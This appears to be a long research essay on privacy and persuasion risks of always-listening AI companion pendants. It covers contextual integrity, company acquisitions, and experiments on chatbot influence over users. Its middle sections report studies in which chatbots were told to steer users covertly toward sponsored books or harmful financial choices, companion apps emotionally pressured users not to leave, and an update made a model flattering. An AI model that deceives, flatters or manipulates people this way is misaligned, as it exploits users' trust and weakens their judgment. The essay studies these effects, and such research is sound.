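A difference of opinion isn't enough to make one flow worse than the other. Sensible friends disagree about how much to tolerate from a brother who drinks, and merely asking the stricter friend for advice doesn't breach his privacy. If every change in advice changed the recipient's role, a provider would commit a violation with almost every release, which is too broad a conclusion. The role more plausibly changes when a retuning alters whose interests the recipient serves or what kind of thing it does with the information. By this test, instructing the companion to raise whichever subject keeps wearers talking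 longest would change its role, even if its advice sounded kind.

After the June update, a wearer who already used the pendant for family advice gets stricter advice. But the brother agreed in March only to a memory aid, and the pendant now advises his sibling on whether to see him. The update therefore changes the provider's role under the terms he accepted, though arguably not under the wearer's.

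Retuning a companion might also change whom it shares a user's secrets with. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated conversations in which one language model held private information and another tried to obtain it. They studied how sharing varied with the situation, the holder's disposition and decision logic, and the underlying model. The simulated holders shared information with recipients who needed it and had a right to it, but also with recipients who had no right to it. A provider that adjusts a companion's disposition to improve its advice should therefore check whether it has also made the companion less discreet. If it has, and the companion can send messages, the companion may pass information to new recipients. Contextual integrity can judge these as ordinary new flows, without any argument about roles.

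### A confidant who takes an advertiser's money

Suppose the wearer tells a friend about the brother's drinking, and a private clinic later starts paying the friend for referrals. The friend tells no one else about the drinking, but recommends the clinic to the wearer at their next lunch.

Many people would think the friend had misused a confidence, and some would regret speaking as soon as they learned of the payments, before hearing any recommendation. Checking who received what would reveal nothing wrong, because the clinic has learned nothing about the brother. Under the argument from roles, the problem is that the wearer told a friend and a salesperson now holds the information. Even if the clinic is excellent, the wearer has lost the reason to take the advice at face value, and someone the brother never chose to tell can now make money from his trouble.

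Some professions already regulate this kind of conduct through duties that come with the role and cover use of information as well as disclosure. American rules of legal ethics, for example, generally forbid lawyers to use a client's information to the client's disadvantage without informed consent, even if they tell nobody. Of the four cases, paid advice best supports the argument, and it would apply to a pendant whose provider began to sell recommendations.

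### An update that stops the companion helping to hide drinking

Now suppose the wearer is the one who drinks. For months the pendant has drafted excuses to the wearer's employer and suggested where to put the bottles before guests arrive. The provider then retunes it to refuse such requests and suggest seeing a doctor. The wearer confided in a device that helped hide the drinking, and that device now discourages it while still holding a complete record. If a change of role makes old information inappropriate to hold, this update seems to violate the wearer's privacy, although the provider plainly ought to make it.

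Under Nissenbaum's heuristic, a departure from a norm is only a prima facie violation, and this one serves the wearer's health and probably other people's safety. Sophia Wushanley described such cases differently at the 2026 symposium. In her view, privacy often obstructs other goods, and a loss of privacy can be justified when those goods outweigh it. The provider may go ahead under either description.

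The argument is still useful here, because one release can contain several changes that need different amounts of justification. The pendant needs no stored information to refuse to write an excuse. If it starts bringing up last winter's binges unasked, it uses old confessions in a new role, and the provider needs a better reason. If it alerts the employer, it creates a flow to a new recipient. Register and colleagues describe a similar problem with an AI psychotherapist that can report danger. It can break confidences by reporting too readily or fail to protect people by reporting too rarely, and patients who can't tell how sensitive it is may say less. Retuning could change that sensitivity after the patient has spoken.

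### What happened to stored data when Bee and Limitless were sold

The sale of a company can change a provider's aims more than any edit to a prompt. According to The Independent, when news of Amazon's purchase of Bee came out in July 2025, Bee's policy, as stated on its website, was to discard audio after processing it and not to sell customers' data or use it to train AI. Amazon promised to give users more control but did not commit to Bee's audio policy, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

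Amazon seems to have kept that policy and added to it. Amazon later wrote that Bee never stores audio and that a new layer of privacy stops anyone else, including Amazon and Bee, from reading a customer's transcripts and summaries unless the customer shares them. During the same period, Bee expanded beyond recording meetings and lectures, which is how many customers had first used it. It now looks for trends in the wearer's feelings and "shifts in your relationships", recommends personal goals, drafts emails and draws on months of conversations. A remark that the brother made near a note-taking device can now be used by something like a life coach.

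Fewer people can read the transcript than before, but the software does more with it. If only the recipients mattered, this would be a clear improvement in privacy. The argument from roles still gives a reason for concern about people who spoke before the new features arrived.

The terms are less reassuring than the product description. The privacy page on Bee's website now carries Amazon's general *Privacy Notice* (2026), which lists advertising and generative AI development among the uses of customer information. It isn't obvious how either use could involve transcripts that Amazon can't read. In the notice, Amazon promises that customer information acquired with a business will stay subject to the earlier privacy promises unless the customer consents otherwise. It also promises not to make its policies materially less protective of information it has already collected unless "affected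 customers" consent. Amazon wouldn't need the brother's consent, although he would be affected, because he isn't a customer.

Limitless, which made a pendant that recorded and transcribed conversations, announced its sale to Meta on 5 December 2025. Siroker (2025), in *Limitless has been acquired by Meta*, told customers that "your data will remain safe" and that they could export or delete it. Those who stayed had to accept new terms and in return got a free subscription and support through 2026. In the European Union, Britain and five other countries, the service stopped that day, and customers had two weeks to download their information before Limitless permanently deleted their accounts. The brother had no say in what happened to his remark. It was due for deletion if the wearer lived in London, but if the wearer lived in New York, it remained until the wearer deleted it or a chosen time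 limit ran out.

Limitless' *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day of the announcement, still names Limitless AI, Inc. as the company that collects the recordings, so the recipient has not formally changed. But the policy lets Limitless disclose information to affiliates to develop products "across our corporate group", which now includes Meta. Under another clause, the policy in force when the company collected the information still governs its use after a sale, so one account can contain recordings under two sets of terms.

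This clause comes close to what the argument from roles recommends, since it ties old information to the conditions under which people gave it. But the policy restricts only what the company may do with data, and it allows purposes as broad as providing and improving its services. It doesn't limit what the device may encourage, so Meta could comply fully with the old policy and still give the pendant new values.

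The change can also come years after the sale. Google completed its purchase of Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, in 2021. It gave people who still had Fitbit accounts until 19 May 2026 to move to a Google account or lose access, and said it would start deleting data on 15 July.

### Objections to the argument

If purpose is part of what people accept about a flow of information, a change of purpose can break the norm. Contextual integrity, as it stood in 2010, largely treated what a recipient does later as separate from the flow, which is why Nissenbaum has considered adding a sixth parameter for use. But people who judge flows don't seem to separate the two. Two of Cuadra's participants thought it inappropriate for a company to receive the times they had used the device, then changed their minds when the interviewer suggested that the data would improve the product. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider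 report that Chanenson and Chetty interviewed 19 high school students about school software and found that purpose mattered more to the students than the type of information.

A critic might agree that there is a wrong but classify it as manipulation or breach of trust, not a privacy violation. The classification matters little for the wearer but more for the brother, because the provider isn't manipulating him and he never entrusted it with anything. If the wrong concerns privacy, he has a complaint of his own as the subject of the information.

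Others will object that the provider was always the recipient, so the wearer and the brother got what they should have expected from a company that can update its product. This challenges the claim that values help define a role, and few studies address it directly. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes a survey that tested anonymity, confidentiality, consent and exchange as conditions on the flow of chatbot data, but none of these concerns what the chatbot encourages.

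Still, the objection doesn't help the provider much. If the provider's role was the one it advertised, such as a memory aid, a retuning can depart from that role. If its role was always "a company that may use this for whatever it later decides", the role hasn't changed, but the original flow was much harder to justify, because few people would accept a guest at a family dinner on those terms.

The objection that human friends change too is harder to answer. A friend who hears about the relapse may later join a strict temperance movement, and we don't usually say that it is now wrong for the friend to know the secret. One reason is that people can't delete what they remember, so demanding it would be pointless. A provider can delete a memory or stop the new model from accessing it. The German case about the photographs suggests that we do expect people to reconsider keeping a record they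 could destroy after the relationship changes. Friends also change their own values, and the change shows in conversation, whereas a provider changes the companion for the provider's own reasons, perhaps without a visible sign.

These differences don't cover every case. If a provider announces a change that makes a companion a little stricter, and the wearer likes it, the companion is enough like the converted friend that talk of a privacy violation seems overblown. The argument is sound when retuning changes whose interests the companion serves, but weak if only its opinions change.

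### Verdicts under access and control

Register and colleagues compare contextual integrity with two older theories of privacy, one defining it as limited access to personal information and the other as control over that information. They treat the three theories as complementary. Changing a companion's values shows why one theory may not be enough.

On the access theory, a person loses privacy when somebody acquires information about them. Retuning a model gives nobody new information, so it does not change anyone's privacy. The exception involves strong access, which requires understanding the information's meaning on one view that Register and colleagues discuss, and conscious experience on the other. On either view, replacing a model that lacked the relevant capacity with one that had it would reduce the brother's privacy, even if the new model gave the same advice. The June update would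 not reduce his privacy, although he might lose his sibling's company as a result.

The control theory deals with retuning more directly, because it covers the use of information as well as its transmission. The wearer loses control when the provider uses old confidences for a new purpose. But the theory by itself doesn't distinguish changes that protect the wearer from changes that exploit the wearer, since the provider imposes both. It also fits bystanders poorly. The brother lost control of his words when the pendant recorded them, so he has little control left to lose in June.

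| Change | Limited access | Control | Contextual integrity with the argument from roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The June update about relatives who drink | No loss | Loss for the wearer; little further loss for the brother | Departure from the terms the brother accepted; doubtful for the wearer |
| Paid recommendations | No loss if the advertiser learns nothing | Loss for the wearer | Prima facie violation toward both |
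| Refusal to help hide drinking | No loss | Some loss for the wearer | At most a departure, and a justified one |
| Bee's new protections and features | Gain, because fewer people can read transcripts | Mixed; the wearer can delete data but did not choose the buyer | Better protection from outsiders; new uses of old remarks need justification |

Register and colleagues also list eight values that privacy serves. One of them, people's interest in how others who learn about them will interpret them, explains the brother's position well. Before June, the pendant might have used the stored line to describe him to his sibling as someone who needs a phone call. Afterwards, it might have used the same line to describe him as someone to avoid.

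### Existing norms and norms that companies shape

The argument from roles relies on contextual integrity and shares its weaknesses. The theory starts from established norms, but a companion's role is not established the way a doctor's is. A question about emerging norms exposed this difficulty in a discussion of educational technology at the 2026 symposium. While people are still negotiating a norm, it is hard to tell whether the theory describes the norm or prescribes what it should be. A provider and a brother could disagree in good faith about what role the pendant had in March, and this is probably the argument's weakest point.

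Established norms can also be unjust. At the 2025 symposium, Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin proposed adding a moral minimum that applies in every context (PrivaCI 2025). They based it on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. A flow would be unjust if it pushed someone below a threshold in any of ten core capabilities, including bodily health and affiliation with others, and a gain in one could not make up for a loss in another. The June update might protect the wearer's health but weaken affiliation, so it could fail this test even in a society that had come to accept such updates. The threshold would be hard to set, though, because it would have to fall somewhere between one missed phone call, which is surely above it, and a brother with nobody left to call, who may well be below it.

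Companies can also influence the norms they are judged by. Noah Apthorpe, who had led the earlier survey of smart-home norms, called this "context gaming" at the 2026 symposium. A company shapes users' expectations or exploits contextual cues, for instance with deceptive design, until a questionable flow seems acceptable. Selling a pendant as a friend encourages its owner to apply the norms of friendship, under which it is normal to tell a friend about a brother's troubles. If enough people get used to this, a later survey may find that people consider companions appropriate recipients of family secrets, a result the provider helped produce. Gianclaudio Malgieri had raised a similar concern a year earlier about social media, where users have little say in setting the norms.

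Apthorpe's remedy is to combine contextual integrity with data minimization, the principle in European data protection law that personal data should be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a purpose. A company that has made a flow feel normal must then also show that it needs the data. A pendant that reminds people of birthdays doesn't need a record of a relapse, however friendly it seems. But Apthorpe acknowledges that companies can define their purposes to suit what they want to collect. Retuning makes this easier, because a provider that turns the pendant into a family adviser can then claim to need the record. Data minimization can prevent this only if the provider must justify keeping the record by its original purpose for collecting it.

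## How much influence over the user the provider gains

The June update would do the brother little harm if wearers ignored their pendants' advice. Researchers have recently measured how much a chatbot can change people's choices and opinions when somebody changes its instructions, and whether it has more effect when it knows something about them. Nearly all of this work used short text chats with people recruited online, so it is good evidence of what the models can do but much weaker evidence of how much a pendant would influence its wearer in daily life.

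### Persuasion, advice and manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking what was affecting the decision. Persuasion offers reasons that the person can consider and reject. Coercion removes options, but openly. Deception is a kind of manipulation because giving someone a false belief is a hidden way to steer them. Nudges, which change how a choice is laid out, may or may not be manipulative. A nutrition label isn't, but putting the healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is.

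Suppose the wearer asks the pendant whether to ring their brother. If the pendant replies that he has broken three promises this year and that waiting a week might help, it gives reasons the wearer can weigh. This is persuasion, and it is also helpful advice if the reasons are true and offered for the wearer's benefit. If the pendant instead brings up the broken promises only on evenings when the wearer sounds exhausted, it is manipulating the wearer, even if everything it says is true.

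Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms a person's decision-making even when it is well meant and makes them healthier, though a large enough benefit can outweigh that harm. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, objects that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that researchers need evidence before they claim a loss of autonomy. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns what the harm is, not how much influence a provider has.

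The definition requires manipulation to be intentional and hidden, which fits companions awkwardly. OpenAI didn't intend its April 2025 update to flatter people, so on a strict reading the flattery wasn't manipulation. A guilt trip is often visible to its target, so it often wouldn't count either. For companions, it is more useful to count as manipulation any influence that works by staying hidden or exploiting a weakness, so that the person can't weigh it, whether or not anyone at the provider intended it.

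A companion also influences its wearer before any update. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) audited five models in simulated everyday conversations and found persuasive techniques, mostly appeals to logic or numbers, in virtually every conversation, though nobody had asked the models to persuade. Some of this influence is probably good. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans talk with ordinary chatbots, most of them about policy proposals and a control group about travel. It compared the changes in their views with those in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens read balanced briefings and questioned experts. Average opinion on the proposals tended to move in the same direction in both settings. But people may have changed their views for different reasons, and unlike the polls, the chats did not bring Democrats and Republicans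 closer together. There are no comparable polls for judging a companion's influence on family decisions, such as whether to call a brother.

### Shopping assistants with instructions to sell

The clearest measurement of how much a provider can influence users by changing a chatbot's instructions comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book from a catalog of 5,495. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, at random, so shoppers would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time if nobody steered them. Some shoppers used an ordinary search page. The others talked to one of five leading chatbots, and these shoppers were split into groups that differed in the chatbot's instructions and in what the shoppers knew about them.

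| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

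The detection score is the share of the books a person said were promoted that were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

The difference of 34 percentage points came from the chatbots' instructions, because the neutral and persuading chatbots had the same interface and ran on the same models. Results were similar across the five models, so a provider wouldn't need a special model.

The secretive chatbots sold considerably fewer sponsored books than the blatant ones, but still far more than the search page, and few people caught them. A shop that sees a customer once might prefer the blatant approach, but the provider of a companion that talks to the same person every day might well prefer the subtle one, because it has more to lose from being noticed.

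The labels seem to have helped little. Without labels, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 55.5% in a labeled version run a few weeks later. The drop was not statistically significant, but the published standard errors are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points, so labels may do some good.

Users were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. This is a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics, but it suggests how a pendant could discourage a phone call without criticizing the brother. It could mention the call in one dull sentence and then describe a free Sunday with enthusiasm.

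People didn't seem to regret their books much. About a third in every group kept their book when offered a dollar instead, and after the researchers revealed the sponsorship, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups with persuasion. But choosing a book is a small decision, and each person shopped only once. People probably defend their opinion of a brother more firmly than their taste in novels.

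### Hidden values and hidden incentives

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a companion's values in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They had 336 people discuss US defense spending with one of three chatbots, which were told to argue for less spending, argue for more, or stay neutral. The two that argued were also told to draw on fiscal conservatism without mentioning it. Before and after the chat, people rated on an eight-point scale how much they wanted to spend on defense.

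Ratings fell by an average of 0.44 points with the chatbot that favored cuts, rose by 0.18 with the one that favored increases, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one, which is the right baseline. Relative to that baseline, the chatbot that favored increases raised ratings by 0.43 points, a statistically clear effect, and the one that favored cuts lowered them by 0.19, which could be chance. Wise and colleagues attribute the shifts to the framing alone, but their prompts also told the two chatbots that took a side to persuade, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a value frame from that of plain advocacy. The study also excluded 178 of the 514 people recruited, some of whom had stopped before the required six exchanges, perhaps because the chatbot annoyed them.

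They also report a backfire effect, in which people move away from a chatbot whose values clash with theirs. If this were common, it would limit how much influence a provider could gain by changing a chatbot's values. But the evidence is thin, since 12 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the pro-cuts chatbot ended up wanting more spending, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one.

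Providers' motives are usually more commercial than this, and people often ask chatbots for practical advice. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) used 1,035 conversations to study how hidden incentives affect everyday advice, and measured how people's beliefs changed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that warns users of such steering. It also describes an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which agents with hidden objectives steered people toward harmful financial and emotional decisions although nobody had told the agents which tactics to use. A provider could therefore set a goal, such as more time spent talking to the pendant, and leave the model to find the user's weak points.

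Most of these studies measured beliefs, and people don't always act on a changed belief. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations had sizable effects on political behavior in experiments that included petitions, though signing a petition is easier than cutting off a relative.

### What personal data adds

If knowing about a person makes a chatbot much more persuasive, then every hour the companion listens adds to the provider's influence. Two well-known experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether such knowledge has that effect.

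In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a social or political question for ten minutes, either with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without them. (An increase of that size would turn a 30% chance into about 44%.)

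In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They tried three kinds of personalization, which used people's initial opinions, their reasons and, in two of the three, demographic facts. Together these shifted agreement by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point.

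Much of the disagreement disappears when the results being compared measure the same thing. The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to human opponents without it, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of debating an AI. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. Salvi and colleagues called that difference significant in the original article, but in September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* because they had made a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a 95% interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. That interval includes both no effect and a small effect of the kind Hackenburg and colleagues measured with far more people.

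Control over the model made a bigger difference than personal data. Telling models to fill their arguments with information added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared two releases of GPT-4o of about the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, and found the later one 3.5 points more persuasive. They attribute the gap to OpenAI's further training. An ordinary update therefore had about eight times the effect of personal data. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

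These results suggest that a provider gains more influence from being able to change the companion than from what the companion hears. But they may understate the value of listening to a family. Arguments about taxes depend mostly on general facts, while advice about the brother depends on what he said, how often he has relapsed and whether the wearer still trusts him, none of which appears in a list of six demographic facts. In the shopping experiment, too, sponsored books sold better when the model tied them to the customer's own tastes, though this was again a correlation.

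### Repeated contact and emotional appeals

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Google DeepMind, tested advice much closer to the brother's case. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the person. Closeness to the chatbot and willingness to follow its advice rose at about the same rate in all three groups, although willingness started lower with both personalized versions. On the first day, the version with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on, so its instructions to personalize may have put people off.

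Participants gradually revealed more to the chatbot that remembered them, which would give a provider more information to use. After five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends. Comfort with asking people had also fallen, except among those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show how much of the change came from the chatbot and how much from a week of thinking about relationships. The results do suggest that a provider may gain influence simply because people keep using the chatbot.

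Some companion apps have made it harder to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes a test in which simulated users chatted briefly with six apps and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. In some, the companion implied that it would be hurt if the user left, pressed the user with questions, or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. Because the users were simulated, the test doesn't measure how people react to these replies.

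Such appeals aren't hidden in the sense that Susser and colleagues mean, since the user can read them. But the user may not see that a longer conversation benefits the provider. A pendant could do the same without mentioning itself, for instance by telling the wearer at the end of a long evening that they always feel worse after calling their brother.

### What constant sensing could add

A device that listens all day could give the provider four advantages over a chatbot in a browser:

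- **Timing.** The pendant can raise the subject of the brother just after an argument with him.
- **Mood.** It can hear from the wearer's voice whether they are tired, lonely or angry.
- **Relationships.** It can learn whose opinion counts, and mention that their mother is worried too.
- **Results.** It hears whether the wearer rings the brother, and can try another approach if its first one fails.

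Evidence on mood comes from a small experiment with a virtual reality headset. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people each hold four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of the four, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size, either secretly or openly. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with the data (25 of 47) and 26% of those without it (12 of 46). When the sensing was secret, they also rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale.

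The sensor data may not have caused the effect. The chatbot was also instructed to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and it then asked fewer questions and made more statements. The main experiment had no group with the instructions alone. In an earlier check, judges compared replies and recognized adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the model had both data and instructions, 15.1% with instructions alone and 2.8% with data alone. The judges did not assess whether the replies persuaded anyone. But the result fits the idea that sensing and control reinforce each other, since the model made little visible use of the data without the instructions.

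In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text casually with a chatbot for a month, then used a model to infer their values from the messages. The model's estimates matched their questionnaire answers moderately well, but it overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. A companion with the same bias might be too quick to recommend distance from family. Even so, 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, so people may trust such a model more than its accuracy warrants. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of someone against their interests.

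Seeing whether persuasion succeeded could matter most, because it lets a provider learn what works. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies. This added 2.32 points to the persuasiveness of open models, though much less to that of commercial ones. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system for selling insurance that records which tactics worked on a given persona, how close it came to committing and what concessions it made. Without feedback, models are mediocre at predicting their own success. In tests by Shen and colleagues, their predictions of people's changes in belief correlated with the real changes at only about 0.3 to 0.5. A pendant's microphone would pick up whether the user then made a phone call, for example, so the model wouldn't have to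 guess from the text.

Timing has the least direct evidence. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could tell when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements. The report doesn't show how much more easily a company can sway someone at such a moment.

No experiment seems to have tested a constantly worn device whose provider changed its values during use. A direct test would give wearers' devices different system prompts for several months and record how the wearers treated their relatives. Outside researchers would need the provider's help and would struggle to justify keeping the purpose secret, but a provider could run much the same comparison as a routine product test. Until someone publishes such a test, the claim that changing a device's values could change how people treat their families relies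 on combining results from separate experiments, and each step adds uncertainty.

The error could go in either direction. Daily contact could renew an effect that otherwise fades (in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained after a month). But a wearer also has months to become suspicious. As the title of *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* indicates, a chatbot is less persuasive to people who think it is biased. A wearer who knew about the June update might discount what the pendant says about the brother.

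### Small shifts across many people

Companions can also influence people who don't wear one, through the messages they help write. Bee already drafts emails. Earlier experiments cited in *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that biased writing assistants can change what people write and what they later believe. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models still tended to push the posts in particular directions, for example toward gun control and against atheism.

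They then modeled what happens when people respond to one another's edited messages:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). λᵢ is how strongly they hold to their original opinion, Wᵢⱼ is the weight they give to person j's opinion, and f is the change the AI makes to what j expresses. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 with λ = 0.2, and the AI moves each message 5% of the way toward 1. The first edited messages express an opinion of 0.525. People then adjust to what they read, and the AI edits their next messages too, so opinion settles at about 0.583, more than three times as far from 0.5 as the first edited messages were. In a family whose pendants all make messages about the brother slightly colder, relatives could come to think that everyone else has lost patience with him.

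Tsirtsis and colleagues used mathematics and simulation for this part of the work and didn't test it on people, but they found that a company can control such a bias. When they audited the Grok feature that explains posts on X, its explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favor of abortion rights. They traced the difference to one guideline in Grok's instructions for the feature.

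A provider's influence can be large in total even if it is tiny for each wearer. Suppose an update changes the decision of one wearer in a hundred on a choice that everyone faces, such as whether to see family this weekend. Among ten million wearers, that is 100,000 people. The total is smaller when fewer people face the choice. If the update affects only advice about relatives who drink, and one wearer in twenty has such a relative, it changes the decisions of 5,000 people. The political experiments don't show what share of wearers an update would sway, because they measured the average shift on a scale of agreement, not how many people changed their minds.

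A provider that changes its companion's system prompt pushes every household using it in the same direction. Friends also give bad advice, but their mistakes differ from one household to the next and partly cancel out.

No single wearer could notice a shift of this size. If the chance of a family visit on a given weekend fell from 70% to 69%, a wearer would need records of about 33,000 weekends before the update and 33,000 after it, or more than 600 years of each, to detect the change reliably. The provider could detect it in one weekend by comparing 33,000 wearers who have the new prompt with 33,000 who still have the old one, which is less than 1% of its customers.

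## Disclosure: what users can be told and whether it helps

A provider can tell wearers about a change in advice that they could never detect themselves. Whether this helps depends on what it tells them, because "transparency" covers several different facts. A provider can disclose:

- that the device is sensing
- that the speaker is an AI
- who pays for a recommendation
- what standing instructions the companion has
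- what has changed since last time

A recording light or a spoken warning tells people that the device is sensing, and it is the only item on the list that normally reaches the brother. A notice that the companion is an AI adds little for someone who bought the pendant. Knowing who pays helps the wearer judge a recommendation for a clinic. The standing instructions can explain advice that nobody has paid for, such as a rule to favor distance from relatives who drink. But a wearer who first reads that rule in July can't tell whether it also shaped the advice they got in May unless they know what changed and when.

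### What people want to know about system prompts

In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) studied what system prompts contain and what users want to know about them. They first sorted 1,309 prompts by topic. Only 32 came from official channels, and the rest came from collections that enthusiasts had posted online, including prompts extracted from closed products. They then surveyed 109 people, using real excerpts and mock-ups of a chat app at eight moments, from first use to a system update.

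Of these people, 89% wanted to see system prompts in at least some situations, most often at first use (59.8%), when the system was updated (54.6%) and any time they opened the settings (54.6%). The percentages for each situation appear to leave out people who wanted no transparency, so just under half of the whole sample would have wanted to see prompts at updates. People tended to want the full text in the settings but a summary when starting a new chat. They were least comfortable with instructions that give the AI a role or identity, which are central to a companion.

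The survey also presented eight general arguments against publishing prompts, and over 90% of participants accepted at least one as valid. The most widely accepted argument was security risks (72.5%), followed by misuse (57%) and political weaponization (40%). The security argument is that people who know exactly how a safeguard works can more easily get around it. Participants cared less about companies' brands and legal liability. When asked why they personally might not want to see a prompt, more than half had no reason, and the others mostly said it would be too much information or impractical.

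The survey probably overstates public demand for openness, because about 88% of participants already knew or suspected that system prompts existed, and people can ask for openness in a questionnaire without giving anything up. The survey also can't show whether people would read a system prompt or act differently afterwards.

### Whether warnings change what people believe

Smith and colleagues tested disclosure directly, using the interface that warns people about hidden steering. They recruited 488 Americans to ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer everyone toward a harmful choice, such as risky investments. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, these participants also saw a small tag under each manipulative reply showing the kind of pressure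 it used (emotional, cognitive or social). They could click on the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

People moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale toward the belief the chatbot was promoting when they saw no warnings, and 3.3 points, or 78% less, when they did. The warnings appear to have worked far better than the "Sponsored" labels in the shopping experiment, which made no clear difference, although the two experiments measured different things. One plausible reason is that a label identifies a product as paid for, while the interface showed people how a particular sentence was influencing them.

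The warnings affected people's trust in the chatbot's intentions more than their plans to follow its advice. Even with the tags on screen, people showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%.

The main limitation is that the interface relied on a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, stating which tactic and incentive it was about to use. The researchers also tried a separate AI classifier that was given only the conversation, but it agreed with human judges barely more than chance would predict. The two human judges agreed with each other only moderately. Outside software therefore can't yet provide such warnings reliably. A provider could do so more easily because it knows its own instructions, but a provider that wants to manipulate its customers won't warn them.

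The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether the same warnings would make people reject good advice. It lasted one session, and people may stop noticing a tag they see every day. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosure backfired because people gave biased advice too much weight or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. People may feel less of that pressure with software, since refusing its advice can't offend it, but a wearer who is emotionally attached to a pendant might still feel it. Smith and colleagues also worry that a warning system could make people feel safe talking to a manipulative AI when they ought to leave.

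### What companies publish now

*Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025), a comparison by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google and Meta did not for their main AI systems.

Anthropic keeps an archive of prompts for its Claude apps that goes back to July 2024. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, the one used in some chats with web search turned off. The prompt updates also don't apply to products that other developers build on Claude. The first Friend pendant, for example, reportedly ran on Claude, but its owners could not have found its instructions in the archive.

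xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after the unauthorized edit about South Africa (Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*). The record lets outsiders follow changes closely. Neumann and colleagues used it to trace a week in July 2025. On the 9th, xAI deleted a line that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On the 12th, it added a similar line. Three days later, it told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI.

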